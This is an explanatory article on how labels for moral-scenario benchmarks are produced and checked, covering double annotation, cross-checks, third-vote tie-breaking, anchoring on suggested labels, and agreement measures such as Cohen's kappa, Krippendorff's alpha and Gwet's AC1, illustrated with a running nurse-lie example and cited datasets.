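# Cross-checking and third-vote tie-breaking in labelling moral and social scenarios

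## How a moral scenario gets its label

Cross-checking and third-vote tie-breaking are ways of choosing a label for a text when the people labelling it disagree. Researchers use both to build datasets that test how AI systems judge moral and social situations. Each entry in such a dataset pairs a scenario, which is a short text describing a situation or an action, with a label, which records a judgement of it, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". People called annotators assign the labels, though language models now do some of this work.

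Scenarios and their labels often come from different sources. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 datasets and recorded the source of the scenarios and the source of the labels separately for each. Scruples, an older dataset that many later ones build on, takes its scenarios from Reddit posts. One part of it uses the Reddit community's verdicts on who was in the wrong as labels. In another part, annotators with no special training compared pairs of actions taken from those posts.

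### Why a benchmark needs one label

Developers can use labelled data to train a model or to test it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do anything they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. A benchmark is a test set used for such a ranking, together with a scoring rule.

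The most familiar rule is accuracy, the number of scenarios on which the model's answer equals the stored label, divided by the number of all scenarios. A model that matches 83 labels out of 100 scores 83%. For this to work, each comparison has to come out as a match or a miss. Suppose one annotator chose "wrong", another chose "not wrong", and the file held both. Any answer would match one label and miss the other, and the rule gives no instruction for that case. So somebody has to choose before scoring can start, and the label they store is the final label. (Some scoring rules do use all the votes, but they need a dataset that kept them.)

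Calling the score "accuracy" also implies more than the calculation supports. Clausen and colleagues point out that the term treats human judgement as the moral truth, so that a model is correct whenever it matches people. They prefer "agreement". The number is the same, but the new term makes only the more modest claim that it measures how often a model gives the same answer as a certain group of annotators.

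### The procedure, step by step

In an invented scenario, a nurse tells a grieving daughter that her father did not suffer, though he did. Annotators must label the scenario "wrong" or "not wrong". *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same pair of labels for everyday moral scenarios.

Before labelling starts, the project team writes guidelines that define the labels. Stollenwerk (2023), in *Text Annotation Handbook*, lists the minimum contents as a description of the task, a description of each label, and some examples. Moral scenarios also need rules about what an annotator may assume. Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to judge the scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, add no hypothetical facts, and ignore law and etiquette unless they were directly relevant. Under those rules, an annotator can't excuse the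 nurse by imagining that the daughter had begged for reassurance.

The guidelines set the standard by which a label can later be judged a mistake. They also rule out some answers. One annotator may think the nurse did a small wrong for a good reason, and another may first want to know what the daughter asked. Both must pick one of the two labels, and nothing records their hesitation.

**Training and a pilot.** Annotators then practise on a small batch, which tests both them and the guidelines. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), Becker, Sommer and colleagues collected German passages in which a writer invokes moral values to support a demand. Six annotators practised marking the values, the demands and the people involved in 200 of these passages. The team looked for troublesome categories and ambiguous examples, and added rules for special cases to the manual before continuing. Pilots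 can be smaller. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes one of about 50 samples.

Some projects also use this stage to select annotators. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, screened its annotators on 20 fables that ranged from straightforward to deliberately ambiguous. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) set a minimum level of agreement beyond chance for annotators of a dataset of social-media comments, and all 14 reached it.

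If the pilot shows that people disagree about the nurse because some judge the lie and others judge the nurse's character, the project can clarify the task by adding a rule that annotators should judge the act. A rule that comforting lies are "not wrong" would instead settle the moral question in advance, and any later agreement would only show that the annotators had followed the rule. After its pilot, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) added instructions on procedure only, with no hints about correct answers.

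A pilot produces trial labels and a list of places where the draft guidelines failed. Stollenwerk suggests that labels settled in discussion can go into the final dataset if the guidelines haven't changed dramatically since. Otherwise, the only record of a disagreement is the rule that resolved it, and later readers of the manual may not know that anyone disagreed.

**First-round labels.** Annotator A reads the scenario and marks it "not wrong". The label doesn't include A's reason unless the form asks for it, though the reason may hold most of the moral content. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, annotators who called an everyday action wrong also ticked one or more of ten principles, including harm, veracity (telling the truth) and beneficence (doing good to others). Two people could both condemn the nurse, one for the untruth and the other for a lack of respect towards the daughter.

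This happened often with the study's real scenarios. Across all five kinds of moral question, agreement on the final label averaged 0.881 on a scale from 0 to 1. On everyday actions, the overlap between the principles that different annotators ticked was only 0.42. The two measures differ, and ticking several boxes leaves more room for mismatch, so the gap doesn't measure hidden disagreement exactly. A dataset that keeps only the label "wrong" omits these differences in principles.

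A second annotator, B, now considers the same scenario, which A labelled "not wrong". In double annotation, B labels it without seeing A's answer, which gives the project two separate judgements. In a cross-check, B sees A's label and confirms or challenges it, so the project doesn't learn what B would have said alone. In this example, the project uses double annotation, and B labels the scenario "wrong".

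**Detecting conflicts.** The project compares the two annotators' labels for each scenario. If they match, the shared label usually becomes final at once. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of value dilemmas in daily life, follows this rule when two annotators check whether a scenario is fit for use. If the labels differ, as they do for the nurse scenario, the scenario goes on the list of conflicts. The project also uses this comparison to calculate raw agreement, the share of scenarios on which the annotators chose the same label.

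When the first two labels match, the procedure stops, so nobody learns whether a third reader would have disagreed. A settled label can also be wrong. Becker and colleagues had two annotators sort passages into moralizing and neutral, with an expert deciding the conflicts. Three experts later rechecked the neutral passages in the test set and found 278 moralizing passages that the first sorting had missed.

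**The third vote.** When annotators A and B disagree, annotator C, who has the same standing, labels the scenario without seeing their labels. Here C marks "not wrong", which wins by two votes to one. If there are only two possible labels, C must agree with either A or B, so a third vote always settles the disagreement. With more labels, all three annotators may choose differently. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which concerns how AI agents act in risky situations, three annotators labelled each item, and they chose three different labels on 11 of the 243 items.

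The tie-breaker need not be the third person to label. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas, counts its makers' intended answer as the first label. One annotator then labels the scenario without seeing that answer, and a second annotator does so only if the two labels differ. Other projects, including *D2VBench* and the one by Becker and colleagues, use expert adjudication, in which conflicts go to someone more senior or more specialised, who has usually seen both labels. The expert's decision becomes the label, rather than counting as a vote equal to the other two.

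**Storage.** The nurse scenario enters the dataset as "not wrong". Three different histories could have put it there:

| First label | Second label | Third label | Votes | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not wrong | not wrong | none collected | 2–0 | not wrong |
| not wrong | wrong | not wrong | 2–1 | not wrong |
| wrong | not wrong | not wrong | 2–1 | not wrong |

Three more histories, the same ones with the votes reversed, lead to "wrong". A file of final labels reduces all six to two values, so the nurse scenario looks the same as one on which the annotators agreed from the start. The same information is lost when three annotators label every item, because 3–0 and 2–1 votes produce the same label. *AURA-Eval* had 165 unanimous items and 67 that split two to one, so more than a quarter of its items had a dissenter, but the final labels alone would not show which.

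A project can usually keep the individual votes if it chooses to. *AURA-Eval* records its final labels separately from the individual ones. The log in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* records both initial labels, the annotators' confidence, the reviewer's decision and the final label for each comment sent to a senior reviewer. Projects can also use the vote distribution, which is the number of annotators who chose each label, to decide which items to store. *VideoNorms* (2025), a dataset about social norms in television scenes, accepts an item when all three annotators agree. It sends a two-to-one split to two more people and then requires four votes out of five, so both must join the majority or the item is dropped, as the nurse scenario might have been.

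### Why A and B disagreed

Annotators disagree for three main reasons. One of them may have made a mistake. Perhaps A was tired, missed the words "though he did", and thought the nurse was telling the truth. The instructions may have been unclear, so that A judged the nurse's intention while B judged the lie. Or A and B may have understood the scenario and the question in the same way but hold different values, so that B thinks a daughter is owed the truth about her father's death while A thinks kindness matters more at that moment.

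People labelling moral scenarios often disagree over values because the scenario already supplies the facts, such as whether the father suffered. They still have to weigh honesty against comfort, and careful people weigh them differently. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) contrasts this with object recognition, where "this is a cat" is not in dispute.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled the same 100 dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on the status of the person described 83% to 89% of the time. They agreed on which action was preferable only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. The annotators had the consequences of each action written out for them, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The project settled these disagreements by majority vote. The sample is small, but it suggests that moral questions may often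 need a third vote.

A third vote may not be the right way to settle a disagreement between annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) contrasts the long-standing practice of merging labels to recover a single truth with a newer approach that treats variation between annotators as information. Merging makes sense if annotator A misread the text, because there is a correct reading to recover. But if A and B weigh honesty and kindness differently, C's vote mainly shows which of them C agrees with.

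One question about this procedure is whether the third vote reduces label error, meaning final labels that are wrong by the dataset's own standard. C can misread a scenario as easily as A did. Another question is what the final label means when the scenario is contested, meaning that informed and careful people would still disagree about it. The stored "not wrong" might describe the nurse's conduct, or only the judgments of the three people who happened to be on the project.

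If C had voted the other way, every model that answers "not wrong" would lose a point for the same answer. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the method of combining ratings can change results. Three specialists rated 660 AI answers to legitimate professional requests, and an adjudicator resolved what they left unsettled. By the adjudicated label, 13.6% of the answers broke the relevant code of ethics. The figure was 18.9% when the majority decided and the adjudicator only broke ties, and 21.3% when every rating counted separately.

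## Labelling a second time and checking a label already given

Double annotation and cross-checking both give annotator B a scenario that annotator A has already labelled. B sees A's label only in cross-checking, so A's answer can influence B's only in that case.

The names vary, and one common name, "cross-annotation", is misleading. Stollenwerk uses it for double annotation and calls the cross-check "reviewing". In reviewing, annotators each label their own part of a batch and then swap parts. The handbook introduces agreement scores only for cross-annotation, where there are two separate labels to compare.

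### Why a confirmation is not a second label

Suppose A has labelled 100 scenarios, and B, working blind, would have labelled 20 of them differently. Double annotation would show raw agreement of 80%. In a cross-check, B will probably let some of those 20 labels pass. B may trust A, read less carefully because an answer is already there, or consider "not wrong" a defensible verdict on the nurse despite preferring "wrong". If B lets half of the 20 pass, the project records 90 confirmations and 10 challenges, which looks like better agreement even though the people and the scenarios are the same.

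In general, let *d* be the share of scenarios on which B would have differed from A when working blind, and *p* the share of those that B lets pass after seeing A's label. If B never challenges a label that B would also have chosen, then:

confirmation rate = 1 − *d*(1 − *p*)

The confirmation rate is 0.90 both when *d* = 0.20 and *p* = 0.5 and when *d* = 0.10 and *p* = 0. A project that knows only its confirmation rate therefore can't tell how often a pair disagree. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from label frequencies alone, doesn't help because it too needs two labels given separately.

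This matters for tie-breaking as well. In the example, ten of the 20 conflicts never surface, so no third annotator ever sees them.

Losing some of the 20 differences is useful, however, because a few would have been B's own mistakes. If B had skimmed past the words "though he did", seeing A's label might prompt a second look. A cross-check is a sensible, easy way to catch such slips, but a poor way to find out how many people share a moral judgement.

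### What "two rounds" can mean

Labelling in two "rounds", "stages" or "phases" can mean either labelling items a second time or checking labels already given. Becker and colleagues used both methods on the same corpus. Two annotators independently sorted passages into moralizing and neutral, with a kappa of 0.71. One person then marked the values, demands and people in each file of moralizing passages, and another reviewed the file, making corrections and additions and raising open questions with the team. The marking took too much time for full double annotation to be feasible.

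So the 0.71 applies only to the sorting. It can't show whether two people would independently have found the same moral values in a passage. That task is harder because there are six pairs of values to choose from and a passage often contains more than one value.

The later recheck by three experts was also a cross-check, since they looked only at passages already labelled "neutral". They evidently didn't defer to that label, as they found 278 missed moralizations. But checking only "neutral" labels can't correct passages wrongly labelled as moralizing. In the finished test set, 44.7% of passages are moralizing, compared with about 18% in the training and development data, which had no such recheck. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra refinement of the test set.

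In *HISTOIRESMORALES* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025), there were two annotation rounds and neither produced a moral label. The dataset is a French version of 12,000 short English stories, each containing a norm, an action that follows it and an action that breaks it. A language model did the translating, and the two rounds tested its work:

- In the first round, three annotators judged translations of 100 stories on meaning, grammar, names and fit with French culture. The majority approved more than 90% on every criterion except names, where it approved 83%.
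- In the second round, three annotators compared two translations of each of another 100 stories. In 80% of cases the majority preferred the version that the model had produced after seeing examples of corrected errors.

These were real majority votes, but they decided how to instruct the translating model. The labels "moral" and "immoral" came with the English originals.

Leteno and colleagues checked the moral content separately. Four French annotators considered 500 norms, with moral and immoral actions, and indicated whether each judgement held from a French point of view. This is closer to a cross-check than to fresh labelling, because the annotators were assessing judgements already in the dataset. The team counted an entry as accepted if no more than one of the four disagreed, and as uncertain if two did. They accepted 98% of the norms, a figure that includes any with one dissenter.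 For the immoral actions, most annotators rejected the label in 4.2% of cases and the four split evenly in another 7.2%.

Two phases can also mean doing the same task again with more information. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset about toxic posts, annotators first rated the original post, then rated it again with context added. The added context may explain a change in rating, so the change doesn't count as a conflict between two people.

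### A cross-check from start to finish

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese benchmark of about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The material comes from a television programme about morality and from moral failings described in newspapers and academic papers. Each question describes a scene and offers three courses of action. One fits a list of five moral principles (goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation), one breaks at least one of them, and one has no moral content. Annotators built the questions with help from ChatGPT and set the right answer as they did so. The second annotator therefore receives a finished question with its answer.

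The project had 15 annotators, all senior students, and three experts. Everyone received training and then took a test. The pass rate for annotators reached 90%, and the experts had to reach 95% consistency with one another. The work then went as follows:

1. An annotator turns one programme summary, or one reported moral failing, into question material.
2. The annotation platform sends the result to at least one other annotator, chosen at random, who confirms it or reports a problem.
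3. Reported problems go to the experts. If at least one expert agrees that there is a problem, the material returns to the original annotator, with feedback, for another attempt.
4. If no expert agrees, the annotator who reported the problem gets extra training.
5. The experts also review material that at least two annotators have found free of problems. If any expert spots a discrepancy, the material goes back for reannotation.

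One expert's objection sends an item back, however many people have approved it, and nobody casts a third vote. The fifth step is a strength because it can catch mistakes that two annotators share.

The fourth step, confirmation, is more doubtful. Yu and colleagues introduced it to reduce ethical bias among annotators, but it works only if annotators are willing to challenge each other. An annotator who challenges and loses gets more training, while one who approves a bad question faces no similar consequence, so an unsure annotator has a reason to click "confirm".

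The 90% and 95% thresholds come from the test before the work began, so they don't measure agreement on the finished questions. The procedure can't measure that agreement because it never collects a second independent answer. To get one, the project would have to hide the intended answer and ask the second annotator to choose among the three options.

Annotators and experts judged the material against eight rules. Yu and colleagues give the share of violations of each rule before any corrections:

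| Rule | Violations | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| The text is coherent and free of grammatical errors and typos | 0.80% | wording |
| No real personal names | 1.70% | wording |
| The three options are of similar length | 2.33% | format |
| An option that goes against the scene's rule of conduct must also break one of the five moral principles | 1.20% | moral judgement |
| No assertive or absolute tone in the options | 6.91% | wording |
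| In dilemmas, the added reason for breaking the rule joins smoothly onto the scene | 3.10% | wording |
| No excessive explanation in the options | 3.52% | wording |
| The third option is an action, has no moral implications and doesn't resemble the other two | 13.68% | format, with some moral judgement |

Six of the eight rules concern wording or format. Only the rule about the five principles directly concerns whether the "wrong" answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues explain the need for this rule with the example of a delivery worker who sees someone drowning. Jumping into the water goes against the rule of delivering food on time, but it isn't immoral, so it can't serve as the wrong answer.

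Applying the rule about the third option also takes some moral judgement, because a checker has to decide whether an action is morally neutral. The 13.68% for this rule also includes options that were too similar to the others or weren't actions, so it's unclear how much of it involved moral judgement.

The figure of 1.20% may be low because the annotators rarely got the morals wrong, or because the checkers, who could see the intended answer, rarely questioned it. Having a second person answer even a few hundred questions without seeing the intended answer would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

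### When the intended answer counts as a vote

*CLASH* avoided that problem by keeping the intended answer hidden. It pairs each of 345 high-stakes dilemmas with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" who holds certain values. A language model drafted the descriptions, and human inspectors edited each one until it clearly led to an intended answer, such as "yes, A would find this acceptable". That answer counts as the first vote, so when an annotator's response differs from it, the next annotator breaks the tie.

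The paper acknowledges that a third person usually breaks a tie, and argues that the inspector is in effect the first annotator. The tie-breaker answers independently, as a third vote requires, but the inspector's vote is the weak point. An ordinary first annotator judges a fixed text, whereas the inspector had a target answer and changed the text to fit it, so the inspector's "vote" records what the description was supposed to convey. That leaves at most two independent readings, and only one where the first annotator gave the intended answer.

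This check is reasonable for *CLASH* because it tests whether a description is clear enough for a reader to recover the intended answer. If the first annotator misses the answer and the second finds it, the first probably misread the description. If both miss it in the same way, the description is unclear. But the result shouldn't count as three people's moral opinions.

The same applies to the dataset's agreement score of 0.985, which is extremely high for moral questions. The project had five inspectors and three annotators and averaged Cohen's kappa over the pairs, so the score includes agreement between annotators and the people who had shaped the text to produce a particular answer.

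The question asked matters even more. In the paper's example, people will disagree about whether a kidney should go to the patient with the better chance of survival or the one who has waited longer. If they read that Character A puts fairness above utility, they can agree that A would choose the patient who has waited longer, whatever they would do themselves. Similarly, two people who disagree about the comforting lie in the nurse scenario could both agree that someone who puts honesty above kindness would object to it.

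The authors expected high agreement for this reason, but the task isn't trivial. Two outsiders who knew nothing about the research answered questions on 50 of the dilemmas with 92.8% accuracy. Accuracy and kappa are different measures, so this figure can't be compared directly with the kappa of 0.985, but it suggests that readers outside the project found the intended answers somewhat less obvious.

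### How strongly a visible label pulls

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a value they have already seen. To test whether it affects cross-checks, an experiment could give some annotators a blank form and others a form with a label already on it, and compare the results. There appears to be no such experiment on moral scenarios.

The nearest is probably a study of themes in conversations. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label quotes from community discussions about health and vaccination. A quote could have several labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends, and reasonable people could disagree about them. Five annotators labelled each of 200 quotes. Some groups worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by the language model GPT-4. The researchers then counted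 how many of the model's labels the annotators had also chosen:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| all 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, and the highest figure for all five annotators came from labels that were already highlighted on the form. The suggestions also changed the content of the dataset. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to four quotes when annotators worked unaided, and to 19 when they saw the model's suggestions as text.

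Carelessness doesn't explain this very well, because annotators with suggestions took no less time than the others and failed simple comprehension questions about as often. They also reported more confidence in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues point out that annotators agree with one another more when they are given the same suggestions, so the people running a project could mistake the effect of the suggestions for reliability.

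Moral labels would not necessarily show the same 40-point jump. With 20 possible labels, an annotator can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion is then a useful reminder, but an annotator choosing between "wrong" and "not wrong" has no label to overlook. The suggestions also came from a model, and annotators might treat a colleague's label differently.

An older experiment on grammar, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used human labels from five students with two months of training and several more months of practice. One student labelled the words of a sentence by part of speech, and another reviewed those labels without knowing where they came from. The reviewers accepted 98.24% of the labels. When pairs of students labelled the same sentences separately, they agreed on 94.78%.

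In the formula above, *d* is about 5.2% and the reviewers challenged about 1.8%, so *p* is roughly two-thirds. This estimate is rough because the reviewed sentences came from essays by learners of English and the others from a newspaper, and because some of the missing challenges would have been the reviewers' own errors.

The same study has a cleaner test, on a single set of sentences. Students produced three sets of final labels, two by correcting the output of two automatic grammar tools and one from human labels. The tools were about equally accurate when scored against the set from human labels, but each beat the other when scored against the set made from its own output, by an average of 1.15 percentage points for parts of speech and 3.88 points for full grammatical structure. This bias toward the labels already given appeared even though the form required students to remove a mark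 from each line they approved, so that they couldn't accept a label passively.

It also made the labels worse. Where the human set and a corrected set differed on a part of speech, students who hadn't worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing their source. They preferred the human version in 64% of cases for one tool and 57% for the other, although the second result wasn't statistically significant at the study's threshold.

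In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, students who saw suggested labels agreed with one another more and were also more accurate, and they rejected some of the suggestions. A pull towards the labels shown can improve the data if those labels are mostly right and the task has right answers. That defence is much weaker for contested moral scenarios, which may have no agreed answer.

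The number of corrections annotators make doesn't show whether the suggestions anchored them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video labelling, annotators accepted only 24.2% of the suggested segments unchanged. But the paper notes that people who edit a suggestion may still base their work on its structure, when they might have created something different from scratch.

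The effort required to disagree with a label also affects how well people check it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment on an objective task, in which annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had already labelled. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a label as incorrect made fewer corrections and left more errors uncorrected than those who didn't have to.

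Moral labelling projects can have the same imbalance. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators saw a moral label and an explanation written by a language model. They could accept the label by ticking "yes", but if they ticked "no", they had to find the right moral principle themselves and highlight who did what to whom. A high rate of "yes" on such a form would be hard to interpret.

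### Getting both kinds of information

A project can have both independent labels and a check for slips if it collects the labels first. Berzak and colleagues had two students label each sentence separately, then had two more students review one version each. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.78% to 95.65%, which the researchers attribute to the removal of errors. Because neither reviewer saw both versions, the second figure still measures agreement between independent labels. This method requires four people to work on every sentence.

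An easier option is to run a cross-check but hide A's label on a random sample of scenarios. This adds little work, because B answers each scenario once either way. Suppose B confirms 95% of the visible labels but differs from A on 20% of the hidden ones. By the formula, *p* is then 0.75, so B confirms three out of every four visible labels that B would have chosen differently, and these enter the dataset as agreements instead of going to a third annotator.

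## What agreement scores show before a conflict is settled

Two independent sets of labels let researchers measure how much annotators agree before anyone settles a conflict. The same labels can score 0.90 on one measure of agreement and below zero on another.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 scenarios, with these results:

| | B: "wrong" | B: "not wrong" | Total |
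|---|---|---|---|
| A: "wrong" | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A: "not wrong" | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The labels match on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 scenarios, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither person had read the scenarios. Two people choosing at random would match half the time with two equally likely labels, but only a third of the time with three. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that raw agreement therefore favours datasets with few labels.

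Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is raw agreement. A_e is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Each annotator said "wrong" 55% of the time, so by chance they would both say "wrong" on 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of scenarios and both say "not wrong" on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. These sum to an A_e of 0.505, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39.

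A kappa of 0.39 means that A and B achieved 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 100 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.21 to 0.58.

### Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It uses the same formula, but A_o is the share of matching pairs of labels. If three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs matches, so that scenario contributes 1/3. The chance term comes from everyone's pooled labels rather than from each annotator's own label frequencies.

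Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance, again from the pooled labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a simple version for two annotators, two possible labels and no gaps in the data. In slightly different notation, it is:

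α = 1 − (n − 1) × c / (n₁ × n₂)

Here *c* is the number of conflicts, *n* is the total number of labels given, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the number of times the annotators used each label. The example has 30 conflicts and 200 labels, of which 110 are "wrong" and 90 are "not wrong", so alpha is 1 − (199 × 30) / (110 × 90), or 0.40. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

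Alpha can also handle missing labels and count some disagreements as worse than others. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as small disagreements, but 0.48 when every mismatch counted equally. A project that rates actions from "acceptable" to "very wrong" faces the same choice, so its alpha means little unless it reports which version it used.

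Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, its A_e is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of all labels that are "wrong". This is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and falls towards 0 as one of them becomes rare, whereas chance agreement in kappa rises towards 1.

The next table shows three of these measures for four possible sets of 100 scenarios. The first row is the example above. Fleiss' kappa is within 0.01 of alpha in every row.

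| Both "wrong" | Both "not wrong" | Only A "wrong" | Only B "wrong" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The second row also has 30 conflicts, but A is the stricter judge in all of them. Cohen's kappa goes up because two people with different habits would match less often by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious fault, since a consistent difference between annotators is itself evidence of unreliable data. Artstein and Poesio see some sense in it, because a verdict that an action is wrong deserves more trust when it comes from a strict judge and a lenient one than from two strict judges. But they also recommend alpha or a similar measure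 for estimating whether other annotators would produce the same labels, and they note that the difference from kappa is usually small in practice.

### When one label is rare

In the third row, A and B agree on 90 of 100 scenarios, yet kappa is slightly negative. Each said "wrong" 95 times, so by chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of scenarios. Their actual agreement is a little lower, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

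Kappa is low here, even though A and B may have labelled most of the scenarios correctly, because nothing in their labels suggests that they can tell the two kinds of scenario apart. Each labelled five scenarios "not wrong", with none in common. In the fourth row they agree on five "not wrong" scenarios, and kappa rises to 0.44, although raw agreement is still 0.90.

Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. That proportion is zero out of five in the third row and five out of ten in the fourth. Kappa then depends on very few scenarios, so changing one or two labels can change it a lot.

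AC1 avoids the sudden drop, but it barely changes between these two rows, and it even falls from 0.89 to 0.88 when the annotators start to agree on the rare label. A high AC1 on lopsided data can therefore hide an inability to recognise the unusual cases, which may matter most in a moral dataset.

*TenetBench*, the study of professional ethics by Anichkov and colleagues, reports a kappa of 0.000 for ratings on which even the two annotators who agreed least gave the same answer 94.9% of the time. Specialists were rating whether each test request was plausible for the profession concerned, and one rating made up 98.2% of the total. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one person in a pair gives every item the same label, because raw agreement then equals chance agreement, and that may have happened here. The low score applies to the plausibility ratings, not to the study's main question of whether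 an AI system's answer broke a code of ethics.

For that main question, the study compared a language model's verdicts with the final human labels. AC1 was almost identical for requests designed to conflict with a code (0.915) and for legitimate requests (0.916). Kappa was 0.84 for the conflicting requests but 0.66 for the legitimate ones, where violations were much rarer. Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure before they had any labels, so they couldn't pick whichever coefficient looked best. They also report kappa. Publishing the full table of matches and conflicts would also show how often annotators agreed on the rare label.

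### How high is high enough

Artstein and Poesio describe a convention, common in research on language data, in which agreement scores above 0.8 are considered good and scores from 0.67 to 0.8 are enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, whose early work inspired the convention, later described even 0.8 as a fairly low standard. On a more lenient scale from medical research, the 0.39 in the first example would count as "fair". None of these thresholds was calculated from how much disagreement is acceptable in a moral benchmark.

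The choice of coefficient can also decide whether a dataset passes. During preparation of *TenetBench*, two readers judged whether a piece of text alone could break each of 162 clauses from professional codes. They agreed on 87.7% of the clauses, with a kappa of 0.64 and an AC1 of 0.81. By the convention above, the labels would be too unreliable for tentative conclusions if measured by kappa, but good if measured by AC1. Anichkov and colleagues took the targets for their main comparison from earlier work with kappa and applied them unchanged to AC1. Such targets are easier to reach with AC1 when one label dominates.

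A single agreement score may also cover questions of very different difficulty. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, the three annotators chose the preferable action in each dilemma, judged whether the person described played a good, bad or neutral role, and said which option would be better for that person.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for who would benefit and 0.71 for whether the person's role was good or bad. The second question takes more moral judgement, which may account for part of the difference, though the scores alone aren't enough to establish that. General carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the lower score, because the same three people agreed almost perfectly about who would benefit in the same dilemmas.

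The researchers based their measure of bias on the annotators' answers about who would benefit, and cited the near-perfect agreement on those answers as support. They tested whether learning someone's race or gender made a model more or less likely to choose the option that benefits that person. This test only requires reliable labels for who benefits. A benchmark that scored models on choosing the right action would need to show separately that annotators agree about which action is right.

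### Stability, reproducibility and accuracy

Even a high coefficient supports only some conclusions about the labels. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability:

- Stability is whether the same person gives the same labels when repeating the task. If annotator A calls the nurse's comforting lie "not wrong" today and "wrong" next month, A's labels are unstable.
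- Reproducibility, which Krippendorff also calls replicability, is whether different people who work independently from the same instructions give the same labels.
- Accuracy is whether the labels match a trusted standard.

Stability is the weakest evidence of the three, and accuracy is the strongest. In *TenetBench*, the language model gave identical verdicts on 300 answers in three separate runs, but it could have repeated the same mistakes each time.

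Projects usually can't measure accuracy because they would need a trusted set of correct labels, and a project that already had one would have little reason to pay annotators. Krippendorff therefore recommends measuring reproducibility. For moral scenarios, people may also disagree about whose judgement should be the standard. A project can still check labels against its own guidelines, but that only tests whether annotators applied the rules correctly.

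Agreement between A and B is evidence of reproducibility only if they work separately, follow the same written instructions, and could be replaced by other people with similar qualifications. Hayes and Krippendorff add that the scenarios used for the test should be a random sample of the whole dataset, or close to one. Agreement on the easiest 100 scenarios is weak evidence of agreement on the rest.

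Krippendorff also wants enough annotators to reflect the variety of people who will have to understand the data, and warns that two may be too few. This matters a great deal for moral labels. If three students from the same university agreed closely about the nurse, and three more from there agreed with them, the label would be reproducible among such students, but we would be guessing that hospital staff or bereaved families would choose it too.

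### Why the score must come from the original labels

Krippendorff lists several practices that produce misleadingly high agreement, including letting annotators discuss how to interpret the instructions and settling uncertain cases by consensus. The resulting score no longer shows whether a new group would produce the same labels. Majority votes aren't on his list, but Artstein and Poesio discuss them when explaining his requirement that annotators work independently. They say that if annotators discuss their judgements and then decide by majority, the data can't be used to measure reproducibility.

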